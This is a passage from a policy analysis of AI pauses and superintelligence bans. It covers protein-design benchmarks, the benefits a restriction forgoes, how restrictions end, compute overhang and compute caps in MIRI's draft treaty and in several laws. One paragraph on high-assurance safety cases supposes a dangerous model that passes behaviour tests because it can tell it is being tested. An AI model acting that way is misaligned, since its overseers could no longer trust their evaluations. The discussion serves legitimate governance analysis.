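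OpenAI's models did much better when they started from a known structure. When they wrote new amino-acid sequences for existing structures, 85% of the designs for the target MDM2 bound to it, as did 62% of those for VEGF-A. They also redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of 182 versions bound. For fragments of five antibodies used as medicines, 179 of 272 redesigned versions still bound.

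Some of the computer benchmarks were more impressive. On MotifBench, which tests whether a model can build a protein around a specified feature, OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. On PoseBusters, a test of predicting how small molecules fit into proteins, GPT-6.2 scored 93%, while the specialised model DiffDock-L scored 50%.

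Faisal notes that memorisation may have raised some of these scores, because the structures used in the tests were public. When OpenAI described an earlier protein model in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, it warned that computer evaluations in this field are "often of limited value". The lab results are better evidence, though binding is only an early step towards a drug. OpenAI published no data on how tightly the designs bind, how potent they are or whether they are toxic.

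Specialised models are still far better at AlphaFold's task, predicting a protein's full shape from its amino acids. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's best internal model averaged 0.38 and the specialised ESMFold2 averaged 0.93. A score below 0.5 usually means the model got the overall fold wrong, so a biologist who needs a structure should use the specialised model.

Specialised models also lead in ranking mutated versions of a protein by how well they work, but the gap seems smaller. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) describes a benchmark of 276 such tasks, which thirteen general models attempted without tools. The best of them beat most predictors that use only the sequence, but not the leading specialised model.

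### How far tools and general systems can be separated

The two kinds of model are becoming harder to separate because they are now used together. In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of an experiment in which Claude itself chose, installed and ran specialised models to design minibinders. The specialised models did much of the designing, and two outside labs made and tested the designs. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) reports that 354 of 1,320 designs bound, or about 27%, with hits for 14 of the 15 targets that the labs could measure.

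OpenAI has also made a specialised model from a general one. LLMBase's *OpenAI GPT-4b micro achieves 50x improvement in stem cell research* (2025) reports that the company further trained a scaled-down version of GPT-4o on protein sequences, biological text and 3D structures. A drafter could class this as fine-tuning or as training a narrow scientific model, so a law that treated the two differently would need to specify which category covers it.

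General models can also pick up specialised biological knowledge without being designed as biology tools. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* cites tests in which Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the next amino acid in little-studied proteins about as well as dedicated protein models. They did much worse on shuffled sequences, which suggests they had learned something about real proteins.

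Tegmark is therefore right that society can keep narrow tools while forbidding more general systems. ESMFold2 would work just as well if nobody ever trained another general model. But narrow tools won't necessarily replace what the next general model would have done, especially in planning experiments and choosing which tools to use. Existing general models can do some of that, so the loss depends on how much better the next ones would be.

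If a law exempted AI "for medical research", the developer of the next general model could cite its protein designs to claim the exemption for the whole system. An exemption for models that can do only one kind of work, which is roughly how Aguirre's proposal treats AlphaFold, would cover ESMFold2 and exclude GPT-6.2. But it would also keep GPT-6.2's successors out of medical research.

Narrow tools can also be dangerous. The Future of Life Institute pointed out in 2023 that researchers had shown a model meant to find medicines could generate new biochemical weapons. A restriction that exempts narrow models would still protect society from a loss of control, but misuse of those models would need separate rules.

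### Estimating the benefits a restriction gives up

Suppose that AI's benefits would eventually level off at L a year, and that a restriction lasting d years delays the whole rise by d years. In the meantime, people still get the benefits of whatever AI the restriction permits, which average p a year. The loss is then

forgone benefits = d × (L − p)

The formula uses the eventual level of benefits, L, because a delay also postpones reaching that level. The loss would be smaller if developers caught up quickly after the restriction ended. Any harm the restriction prevented would have to be weighed against the loss.

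To illustrate with invented numbers, if L is 100 and a training pause holds p at 40, a six-month pause gives up 30 and a twenty-year pause gives up 1,200. A superintelligence ban lets general models keep improving, so p might be 80, and twenty years of the ban would give up 400. In this example, the ban gives up a third as much as a pause of the same length, but a twenty-year ban gives up far more than a six-month pause.

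A ban therefore preserves more of AI's benefits only if it doesn't last much longer than the pause would. The ban in the 2025 statement has no fixed term, so the pause in the 2023 letter could easily forgo fewer benefits. However, the ban would begin to forgo benefits only when somebody could otherwise have built superintelligence.

The hardest number to estimate is p under a training pause, because it depends on how much more people can get from present models without further scaling. The loss from the twenty-year pause would be 1,800 if p were 10, and the same as the loss from the ban if p were 80.

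The protein results suggest that p could be fairly high in at least one field. At a hit rate of 10.9%, a lab has to test about nine designs on average to find one that binds, and at 27% about four. The better model saves around five tests, which is useful but small beside the years of human trials a new drug needs. As long as trials are the slow part, better designs won't bring medicines much sooner unless they are also more likely to succeed in people.

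For some difficult targets, though, a stronger model could determine whether a lab finds a drug candidate at all. If Onava tested about the same number of designs for each target, the rate for TrkA was one in 64. With an even harder target, a lab might give up before it found anything.

Researchers can also get more out of existing models. *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (2026) describes a method that helps protein models predict which mutations help or harm. It improved the rankings of all 71 model set-ups on all three benchmarks. The paper's specialised system, VenusREM2, set a record on ProteinGym, the best-known of the three, by raising the average correlation with lab measurements to 0.556, a gain of 0.038. Much of this work could presumably continue under a training pause.

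However, OpenAI's newest internal model did much better than GPT-6.2 on MotifBench, so new general models can still bring large gains, whether or not these come from scale. Narrow models also benefit from scale. While building GPT-4b micro, OpenAI found that performance on protein benchmarks improved predictably with larger models and more data. A strict cap on computing power would therefore lower p further than a pause on general models alone.

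A government could estimate p more directly. It could test a model on a set of problems at the start of a year, test it again at the end with the tools and methods people had developed for it since, and then give the same problems to a new model. If the better tools and methods closed most of the gap between the old model's first results and the new model's, p would be high and a pause would sacrifice little. The study would have to measure results that people value, such as drugs that pass a trial, because a benchmark score can rise without benefiting anyone.

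### The industry's objection and the sponsors' reply

Daniel Castro works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies. In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (2023), he and Patrick Grady argued that fears about generative AI follow a familiar cycle, in which alarm about a new technology grows, peaks and then fades as people get used to it. Rules written near the peak can hold back useful innovation long after the fear has gone.

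Castro's objection applies to both restrictions, though a pause would hold back useful products sooner. He is right that people easily overlook the benefits of products nobody was allowed to build. But the cycle is weak evidence about any particular technology, since people were also alarmed about some things, such as leaded petrol, that proved very harmful. The fading of fear as people get used to a technology is also little reassurance about an event that can happen only once.

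The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act reply that medical progress would continue. In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Rep. Greg Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". This is a good response to the concern that the bill would switch off AI that hospitals and drug companies already use. It is weaker for future models, because the bill would also pause the development of advanced AI, and general models have started to do medical research.

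The bill might apply even to a narrow medical model. One of the bill's precursor traits is the capacity to "uplift" the design of biological weapons, according to Roll Call. A model that designs proteins to block a disease might also help someone design a toxin, so a regulator who read that wording broadly could forbid some of the tools behind the breakthroughs Casar hopes for.

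## Setting the duration and the way out

A long ban can have greater downsides than a short pause even if it forbids much less, so the rule for ending a restriction needs as much care as the rule for starting it. In the four main designs, the restriction runs for a fixed term, lasts until a suitable institution exists, lasts until certain conditions hold, or is permanent unless the legislature undoes it.

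### Four ways to end a restriction

| Design | Example | Who decides that it ends | Who bears the burden of proof | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Pause letter, 2023 (though six months was only its minimum) | Nobody; it ends on a set date | Those who want to extend it | Training resumes |
| Until an institution exists | The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The government that sets up the institution | The government, which must show that the institution is ready | The halt continues |
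| Until conditions hold | Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Not specified | Those who want to build | The ban continues |
| Permanent | The superintelligence ban in the same Act | The legislature | Those who want to repeal it | The ban continues |

A fixed term is the easiest for opponents to accept, because they only have to wait for it to end. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years. Congress didn't renew the ban, so it expired in 2004 without a vote to end it. A fixed-term pause on AI could end the same way, even if the danger had grown.

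In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, Sanders and Casar propose pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has rules and a process for reviewing models. The pause could then end without anyone having shown that a particular model was safe.

Setting up an agency can take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and it opened a year later. Senators who wanted a weaker bureau refused to confirm a director, and its main mortgage rules took effect only in January 2014. That obstruction suited the lenders, but under a halt, similar obstruction would hurt the AI companies, which couldn't resume until the agency was ready. The companies would have a strong reason to help set it up quickly, preferably with weak rules, while people who wanted AI stopped for good would have a reason to obstruct it.

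A halt can also last until a legislature passes a law, rather than until an agency acts. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill Sanders introduced in March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes legislation to protect the public from AI's dangers. According to WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*, that legislation would also have to lift the moratorium explicitly. Even a thorough AI safety law would therefore leave the moratorium in place if it didn't explicitly end it.

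Under the 2025 statement, the ban could be lifted only with scientific consensus and public support, but the statement doesn't specify who would decide when these exist. A statute would have to specify which scientists count, how many of them must agree, and whether public support is measured by a poll, a referendum or a vote in the legislature. Without these details, a court would probably have to decide what counts as consensus.

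Conditions can also take far longer to meet than expected. In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their most radioactive waste permanently. In 2025 the condition was still unmet and the ban was still in force. Power companies couldn't meet the condition by building safer reactors, because it depended on the federal government. AI developers would be in a similar position under the 2025 statement, since they can't produce a scientific consensus or public support by themselves.

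The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) describes another kind of condition in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, which defends a single company pausing and then resuming training if others don't follow. He points out that promises that depend on rivals' behaviour are harder to get than they seem, because the evidence is ambiguous and companies tend not to act on such evidence. Whatever the condition is, outsiders should be able to see whether it holds.

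A legislature can repeal any law it has passed, so a "permanent" ban is one that ends only if it is repealed. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office uses "permanently ban" for the superintelligence half of the bill and "temporarily pause" for the rest. As long as most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate, 41 senators could block either the repeal of a permanent ban or the extension of a fixed-term pause, even if the other 59 wanted it. The drafter therefore affects which minority can prevail by choosing whether the restriction continues or expires if Congress does not act.

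Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that the danger of getting stuck with a restriction is small, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology as valuable as AI is supposed to be. California's nuclear ban gives some reason to doubt this, although the state had other sources of electricity and many of its voters didn't want nuclear power anyway. Grace's stronger point is that too much regulation mostly causes delay, while too little could be catastrophic. Anyone who accepts this should prefer a restriction that stays in force until someone acts to lift it.

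### How overhang works

A restriction that ends on a set date raises a further problem. AI might jump ahead as soon as the pause is over. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as the extent to which leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and the rules allowed it, especially by using more training compute. It builds up as follows:

1. The pause stops large training runs, but chip makers go on selling AI chips and companies go on installing them.
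2. Researchers go on improving their methods and data, and test them in runs small enough to be legal.
3. When the pause ends, a developer can use the extra chips and the improvements in its first new run.
4. That run produces a model well ahead of the last one before the pause, and nobody has any experience with the models that would have come in between.

The size of the jump depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. A new method that halves the compute needed to reach a given level of ability doubles effective compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's newsletter post *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives one researcher's best guess that efficiency grows tenfold a year.

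Growth over six months is the square root of growth over a year, so compute grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, and efficiency by √10, or about 3.2. Multiplying the two, the first run after a six-month pause could use about 7.1 times the effective compute of the last run before it.

The efficiency figure is very uncertain. The newsletter post gives an 80% range of 2 to 50 times a year, which would put the six-month jump between 3.2 and 16. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several lower estimates of roughly 3 to 4 times a year, including an older one from Epoch AI, and these give a jump of about 4.

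The factor of seven is only six months of ordinary progress arriving at once. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by 14 points a year. A developer that caught up completely would therefore release a model about 7 points better than its last one, at about the time it would have reached that level anyway, so the pause wouldn't have delayed anything. People would benefit from whatever they learned during the six months, but they would miss out on experience with the models in between.

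*Against “argument from overhang risk”* criticizes people who raise overhang for often not saying whether they think it makes a pause harmful or just less helpful. The calculation supports the claim that it makes a pause less helpful. To show that a pause is harmful, they would also have to argue that the jump itself is dangerous enough to outweigh what people learned. That could be true of a long pause, but it seems doubtful for one of six months.

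### What the result assumes

The factor of 7.1 assumes that both chips and research keep improving at their current rates. The table shows, for other rates, how much effective compute the first run after the pause could use compared with the last run before it.

| What continues during the pause | After six months | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute, and research | 7.1 times | 2,500 times |
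| Research, with flat spending on training | 3.9 times | About 220 times |
| Growth in training compute, without research | 2.2 times | 25 times |
| Neither | No change | No change |

A developer that keeps its spending flat still benefits from better chips, because performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI.

The growth in chips would be hard to stop at short notice. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. The largest data centres take about two years to build, so most of those that opened during a six-month pause would already have been under construction when it began. A ban on new construction would therefore do little to reduce the overhang from a short pause unless it also covered half-built sites.

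The effect on research depends more on what the pause covers, because some efficiency gains seem to need large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They found that new methods accounted for less than a 100-fold gain in small runs. Much of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times in runs of 3×10¹⁶ FLOP.

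Developers couldn't get gains of this kind while large runs were illegal, and they would find it harder to tell which new methods would produce them. But better data may matter more than better algorithms, as Epoch AI's newsletter post also argues. Developers increasingly use existing models to produce that data, and a pause on training wouldn't stop them. The true efficiency factor for six months is probably somewhat below 3.2, but well above 1.

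The two-year figure of 2,500 is not a literal prediction, because companies with no new models to sell would eventually spend less on chips. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) expects a pause to frighten investors so badly that an AI winter follows, with only the gradual improvement of chips left to drive progress. That seems too strong, because companies would still need chips to run existing models for customers and could later use many of the same chips for training. Still, growth during a long pause would probably be much slower than it is today.

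Developers might also not catch up fully, since they normally solve the engineering problems of very large runs a few at a time. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* found no similar jumps in other technologies. This is some evidence against a full catch-up, although laws rarely hold back a technology while its most important input keeps getting cheaper.

A broader halt, such as MIRI's proposed limits on both research and chips, leaves developers less to catch up on when it ends. A drafter who wants a narrower pause could instead end it gradually, by holding the first new runs to the pre-pause size and raising the limit on a published schedule. The first run after six months would then have about 3.2 times the pre-pause effective compute, instead of 7.1 times.

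A pause that covers only training also gains little time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a model of AI progress to estimate the effects of several slowdowns proposed by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Delaying one pretraining run (the first and usually largest stage of training) by six weeks while research continued would postpone dangerous capabilities by an estimated median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks the actual delay would be slightly longer.

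Making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using each stronger model for AI research would do more. It would postpone the full automation of that research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These forecasts are uncertain and assume that the rule applies to every small improvement from January 2027. Even so, they support MIRI's view that a pause should cover the use of models for AI research as well as their training.

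### What six months could achieve in 2023 and now

In 2023, six months was probably enough time to write a first draft of the safety protocols that the Future of Life Institute called for in its open letter. Anthropic published its first safety policy about six months after the letter, without a pause. But that policy covered only one company, and it fell far short of the letter's standard of safety beyond a reasonable doubt.

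The letter also asked for outside audits, which have taken much longer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois law, signed in July 2026, that will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028, nearly five years after the letter. These will be compliance audits, which check whether a company follows the rules that apply to it, so a company could pass one and still build something dangerous if the rules were weak.

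The letter's requests to governments were even less realistic to meet within six months, as the institute admitted at the time. The US still has no binding national safety rules for frontier AI. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), who runs global affairs at OpenAI, says the company is pushing Congress to adopt some.

A pause is also worth more if researchers know how to use the time. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes between the ability to hold back AI, progress in making it safe, and the ability to judge how risky it is. A pause provides only the first, so its value depends on how much the other two improve while it lasts. Amodei argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much. Outside evaluators also had little access to the companies that year.

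Both have changed. METR's small team needed eleven weeks to study the pace of research at Anthropic, so separate teams could study every leading company within six months, and some could do it twice. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. If other companies did the same, evaluators could use a pause to examine training methods as well as finished models, and developers could fix some of the faults the evaluators found.

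Six months would still be too short to build a regulator or settle whether anyone can control superintelligence. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), his colleagues Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean propose that companies use no more than 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable. They roughly estimate that this would postpone an intelligence explosion by a year if the limit began in January 2027, and say that governments should use the year to set up a more durable system. A six-month pause likewise makes most sense if the law specifies in advance what will replace it.

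### Aguirre's test

Anthony Aguirre proposed such a replacement in September 2026. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, quotes it as a better model than a permanent ban. It would let companies keep developing narrow tools, as well as systems they can reasonably expect to be "significantly below the current frontier" in software development, cyber and autonomous abilities. They could develop systems with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only if they "can demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that alignment, control and oversight are sufficient.

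Under Aguirre's wording, an independent authority would decide whether to allow each system, and the developer would bear the burden of proof. The system would stay illegal if the developer couldn't make its case or if no government had set up an authority to hear it. The wording would therefore impose a halt until an authority exists and a licensing regime after that, which is what Ball called Tegmark's similar idea.

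The burden of proof can decide the outcome even when everyone agrees on the evidence. Suppose all the experts think a planned system has a 20% chance of being dangerous. The developer could go ahead if a regulator had to show that the system was more likely than not to be dangerous, but not if the developer had to show that it was very probably safe.

"High assurance" is also a demanding standard. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* discusses what it would take to reduce existential risk to 0.25%, and argues that reaching an 80% chance of safety may be much easier than being very confident of it. To get from an 80% chance of safety (odds of 4 to 1) to 99.75% (odds of 399 to 1), a developer needs evidence that is about 100 times as likely if the system is safe as if it is dangerous.

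Ordinary tests of behaviour are much weaker than that. If a safe model always passes a test and a dangerous one passes half the time because it can tell it is being tested, a pass only doubles the odds that the model is safe. The developer would need seven such tests, and they would have to be independent, which is unlikely if the model notices all of them in the same way. Aguirre's test might therefore stop frontier development for years. A legislature that wanted a lower bar would have to write it into the law. Otherwise, the authority would come under pressure to lower the bar case by case.

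The 2025 statement requires scientists to agree about superintelligence in general, so a careful developer has to wait until scientists expect the whole field to be safe. Under Aguirre's wording, the same developer could go ahead once it had proved its own system safe. Aguirre's wording therefore gives companies a direct reason to pay for safety research. A permanent ban gives them much less reason, because no result they could produce would make superintelligence legal unless it eventually persuaded a legislature to repeal the ban.

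But judging systems one at a time creates more chances for a mistake, and a single mistake might be irreversible. Companies with a lot of money at stake would also lobby the authority over every decision. A consensus of many scientists is harder to capture than one agency, and a legislature at least has to answer to voters. Aguirre's wording doesn't require public support, so an authority could approve a superintelligence that most people didn't want. Lifland doubts that governments can block models without making contested judgements, given how immature risk assessment is, but would still rather have governments make those judgements than let companies judge their own work.

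The term "current frontier" is also ambiguous. It could mean the frontier on the day the law takes effect, which is fixed, or the frontier at any given time, in which case every approval raises the limit for all other developers, including those who have proved nothing. A new model roughly as strong as today's best ones isn't clearly covered either, since it is neither significantly below the frontier nor beyond it. A statute could fix both problems by naming a reference model and requiring approval for any model that comes close to it. It could also set a deadline for each decision and treat no answer as a refusal, so that a slow or understaffed authority couldn't let a system through by default.

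## Enforcing a superintelligence ban with limits on computing power

An authority can refuse permission for a system only if it knows that someone plans to build it. Chips are easier to find than plans, so people drafting an enforceable ban on superintelligence tend to end up limiting chips and training runs.

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, shows how a superintelligence ban can come to depend on limits on computing power. Article I forbids states to develop superintelligence "by any means". The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which no inspector could safely test. To make the ban workable, MIRI added a presumption that anyone who trains a model without permission and above the treaty's limits on computing power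 is trying to build superintelligence.

An enforcer then only has to prove how much computing power the developer used. The draft describes no way to rebut the presumption, so the law would treat a company that trained an oversized weather model without permission as trying to build superintelligence.

### The limits in MIRI's draft

| Limit | Rule above the limit | MIRI's main reasons |
|---|---|---|
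| 10²⁴ FLOP for a new model | Training prohibited | Models this size shouldn't be dangerous with the methods of 2025, and the limit leaves some room for better methods |
| 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model | Training prohibited | Governments can't recall models that people have downloaded, but they can prevent large changes to them |
| 10²² FLOP for any training run | Training needs approval and monitoring | Hobbyists won't cross the limit by accident, and models this size have so far seemed harmless |
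| 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent | Chips allowed only in monitored sites | Very few individuals own so many (they cost about $500,000 in 2025), and smaller groups of chips would be even harder to find |

By MIRI's count, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-R1, at about 4×10²⁴, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at about 5×10²⁴. MIRI's draft would let people keep using all these models. As a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have, MIRI cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the great powers scrap dozens of warships. Unlike warships, though, model files that thousands of people have copied can't be scrapped.

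One side effect is that companies with existing models could go on selling systems much stronger than anything a newcomer could legally train.

The separate limit on further training settles where to start counting compute toward a cap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of the computing power used for the original training. For DeepSeek-R1, 1% is 4×10²² FLOP, which would be legal with approval. For a run of 3×10²⁶ FLOP, the example size for 2026, 1% is thirty times the limit. Developers could therefore do very little further training on the strongest models, even to fix a safety problem, unless the treaty's technical body made an exception.

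Anyone planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to give inspectors the training code, access to the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The run could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could order a pause if the model began to show worrying abilities.

### What sixteen chips can do

The limit on chips and the limits on training have to fit together, because nobody would be watching the smaller groups of chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a well-run training project uses perhaps half of that. Sixteen chips therefore perform

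16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

At this speed, the sixteen chips reach 10²² FLOP in 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks, and 10²⁴ FLOP in about four years. MIRI's estimates are half as long because MIRI assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast. On either assumption, someone with sixteen unmonitored chips could easily reach the approval threshold but would need years to reach the prohibition threshold.

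The next table repeats the calculation for larger groups of chips, still in 16-bit arithmetic, and adds how hard MIRI thinks each group would be to find.

| H100 chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Finding a site of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 days | 4 years | Not required |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 7.6 months | May be quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days | Unclear |
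| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 5.6 hours | Easy |

The 1,000-chip row is the most worrying. A hidden site of that size could finish a prohibited run in just over three weeks, and MIRI isn't sure that governments could find it. It's also an ordinary commercial quantity. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that cloud companies often let customers rent hundreds or low thousands of chips for weeks or months, which is enough for a run of about 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would therefore have to cover far more than giant data centres.

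MIRI proposes finding existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work and tips from whistleblowers. Under the draft, each state would have 120 days to gather all groups of more than sixteen chips into declared sites and register them. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. Those with small groups of chips might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

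New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI processors, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. MIRI proposes tracking each AI chip from the factory to a monitored site. China's growing chip industry makes this harder, but it is still much easier than finding chips sold years ago.

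Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing. With 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so a site with slow connections could run models for customers but couldn't easily train a large one. If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Chips that securely report their own use might eventually replace on-site inspectors, but MIRI thinks they could take another two to five years to develop.

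### How other caps and thresholds compare

Miotti's 2023 draft treaty has the same upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but it also prohibits states from allowing anyone to possess or use a system above the limit. Outside estimates put the computing power used to train GPT-4 at about twenty times the limit, so GPT-4 would have become illegal as soon as the treaty took effect. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they were following safeguards, such as outside audits and risk assessments.

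Aguirre would set the training limit a thousand times higher than MIRI would. His example in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* caps training at 10²⁷ FLOP and running a system at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Groups of chips would need closer supervision above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100s at full speed. MIRI's threshold is sixteen H100s.

The example run for 2026, at 3×10²⁶ FLOP, would still be legal under Aguirre's cap. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach the cap in about nine months. Aguirre can set a higher cap than MIRI because his plan also regulates systems by their abilities. Any system that combines strong autonomy, generality and intelligence would need a government to approve its safety plan before training, however little computing power it used.

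Existing laws that set computing thresholds only impose duties on the developers of models that exceed them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, so its developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of these models must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish a safety framework.

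The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a U.S. Senate bill by Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a federal testing programme. Developers that released a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. They would not have to pass the tests, however, so they could release a model that did badly. The bill does not ban superintelligence, but it could lead to a ban later because the programme would give Congress options for preventing superintelligence, including nationalisation.

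| | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| | 10²⁴ FLOP | New training prohibited |
| Miotti's draft | 10²¹ FLOP | Safeguards required |
| | 10²⁴ FLOP | Development, possession and use prohibited |
| Aguirre's example | 10²⁵ FLOP | Registration |
| | 10²⁷ FLOP | Training and use prohibited |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports |
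| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Safety frameworks and incident reports |
| S. 2938 | 10²⁶ operations | Federal testing before release |

The strictest proposals thus apply to the smallest models. MIRI would prohibit training runs that use a hundredth of the computing power needed for S. 2938 to cover them. A threshold that only triggers paperwork can be low without doing much harm, but the laws set theirs high because they aim to manage the risks of the largest models on sale. MIRI's is lower because it wants to stop well before anything dangerous exists.

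Drafters also need to decide whether later training counts towards the total. The U.S. House of Representatives bill *The Frontier Act* (text dated July 2026) adds the computing power used for fine-tuning and other substantial changes to that of the original run, as SB 53 does, so a developer who kept improving a model would eventually cross the threshold. MIRI's draft instead limits each further training run to 10²³ FLOP. It doesn't specify whether several runs on the same model add up, which a final treaty should make clear.

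### Stopping construction instead of training

The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. It has no FLOP threshold. A site counts as an AI data centre if its operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term the bill doesn't define. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or server racks that draw at least 20 kilowatts each.

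In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders calls the moratorium "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". It would not pause training, because companies could continue to train models in the data centres they already have. A data centre with 100,000 H100s working at half speed would finish a run of 3×10²⁶ FLOP in about ten weeks. Companies could keep making models of the present size for as long as the moratorium lasted, and use better methods for each one.

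The bill would make it hard for training runs to keep growing fivefold a year in the US, but it would limit the use of AI just as much. A company that wanted more chips for training would have to take them from its customers or researchers. MIRI's draft does nearly the opposite. It lets the stock of chips grow, within limits that the member states could set, and controls what people do with them.

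The bill's conditions for lifting the moratorium also have little to do with superintelligence. Congress would have to pass laws that provide for federal review of AI products before release, protect workers from losing their jobs to AI and share the industry's wealth with the public. New data centres couldn't raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and local communities could refuse them. A company could comply with all these laws and still build superintelligence for its own use, because the review covers only products it wants to release.

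The bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. The ban would start on the day the bill became law, before the US itself had such laws, so it would probably cover nearly every country. The export ban would make it harder for American companies to move construction abroad.

The bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber, the Associated Press reported in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (PBS, 2026). But a limit on construction has a big practical advantage over a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which no local council could enforce. Everyone can see a building site, and local officials already know how to refuse a permit. By March 2026, more than 100 American communities had passed moratoriums of their own, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, and twelve states were considering them.

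### Why a fixed cap weakens

As training methods improve, a cap that stays the same allows stronger and stronger models. MIRI uses an estimate that efficiency triples every year. After five years, a developer could then do with 10²⁴ FLOP what once took

10²⁴ × 3⁵ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is close to the example run for 2026. A treaty that took effect now with a fixed cap would therefore permit new models about as capable as today's largest ones by the early 2030s.

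The true rate could be much higher. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. The table shows, for different rates, how long a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would stay effective and how soon one chip could do the work of the sixteen that MIRI would leave unmonitored.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Until a 10²⁴ run matches a 3×10²⁶ run of today | Until one chip matches sixteen of today |
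|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 times | 2.5 years | 1.2 years |
| 60 times | 1.4 years | 8 months |

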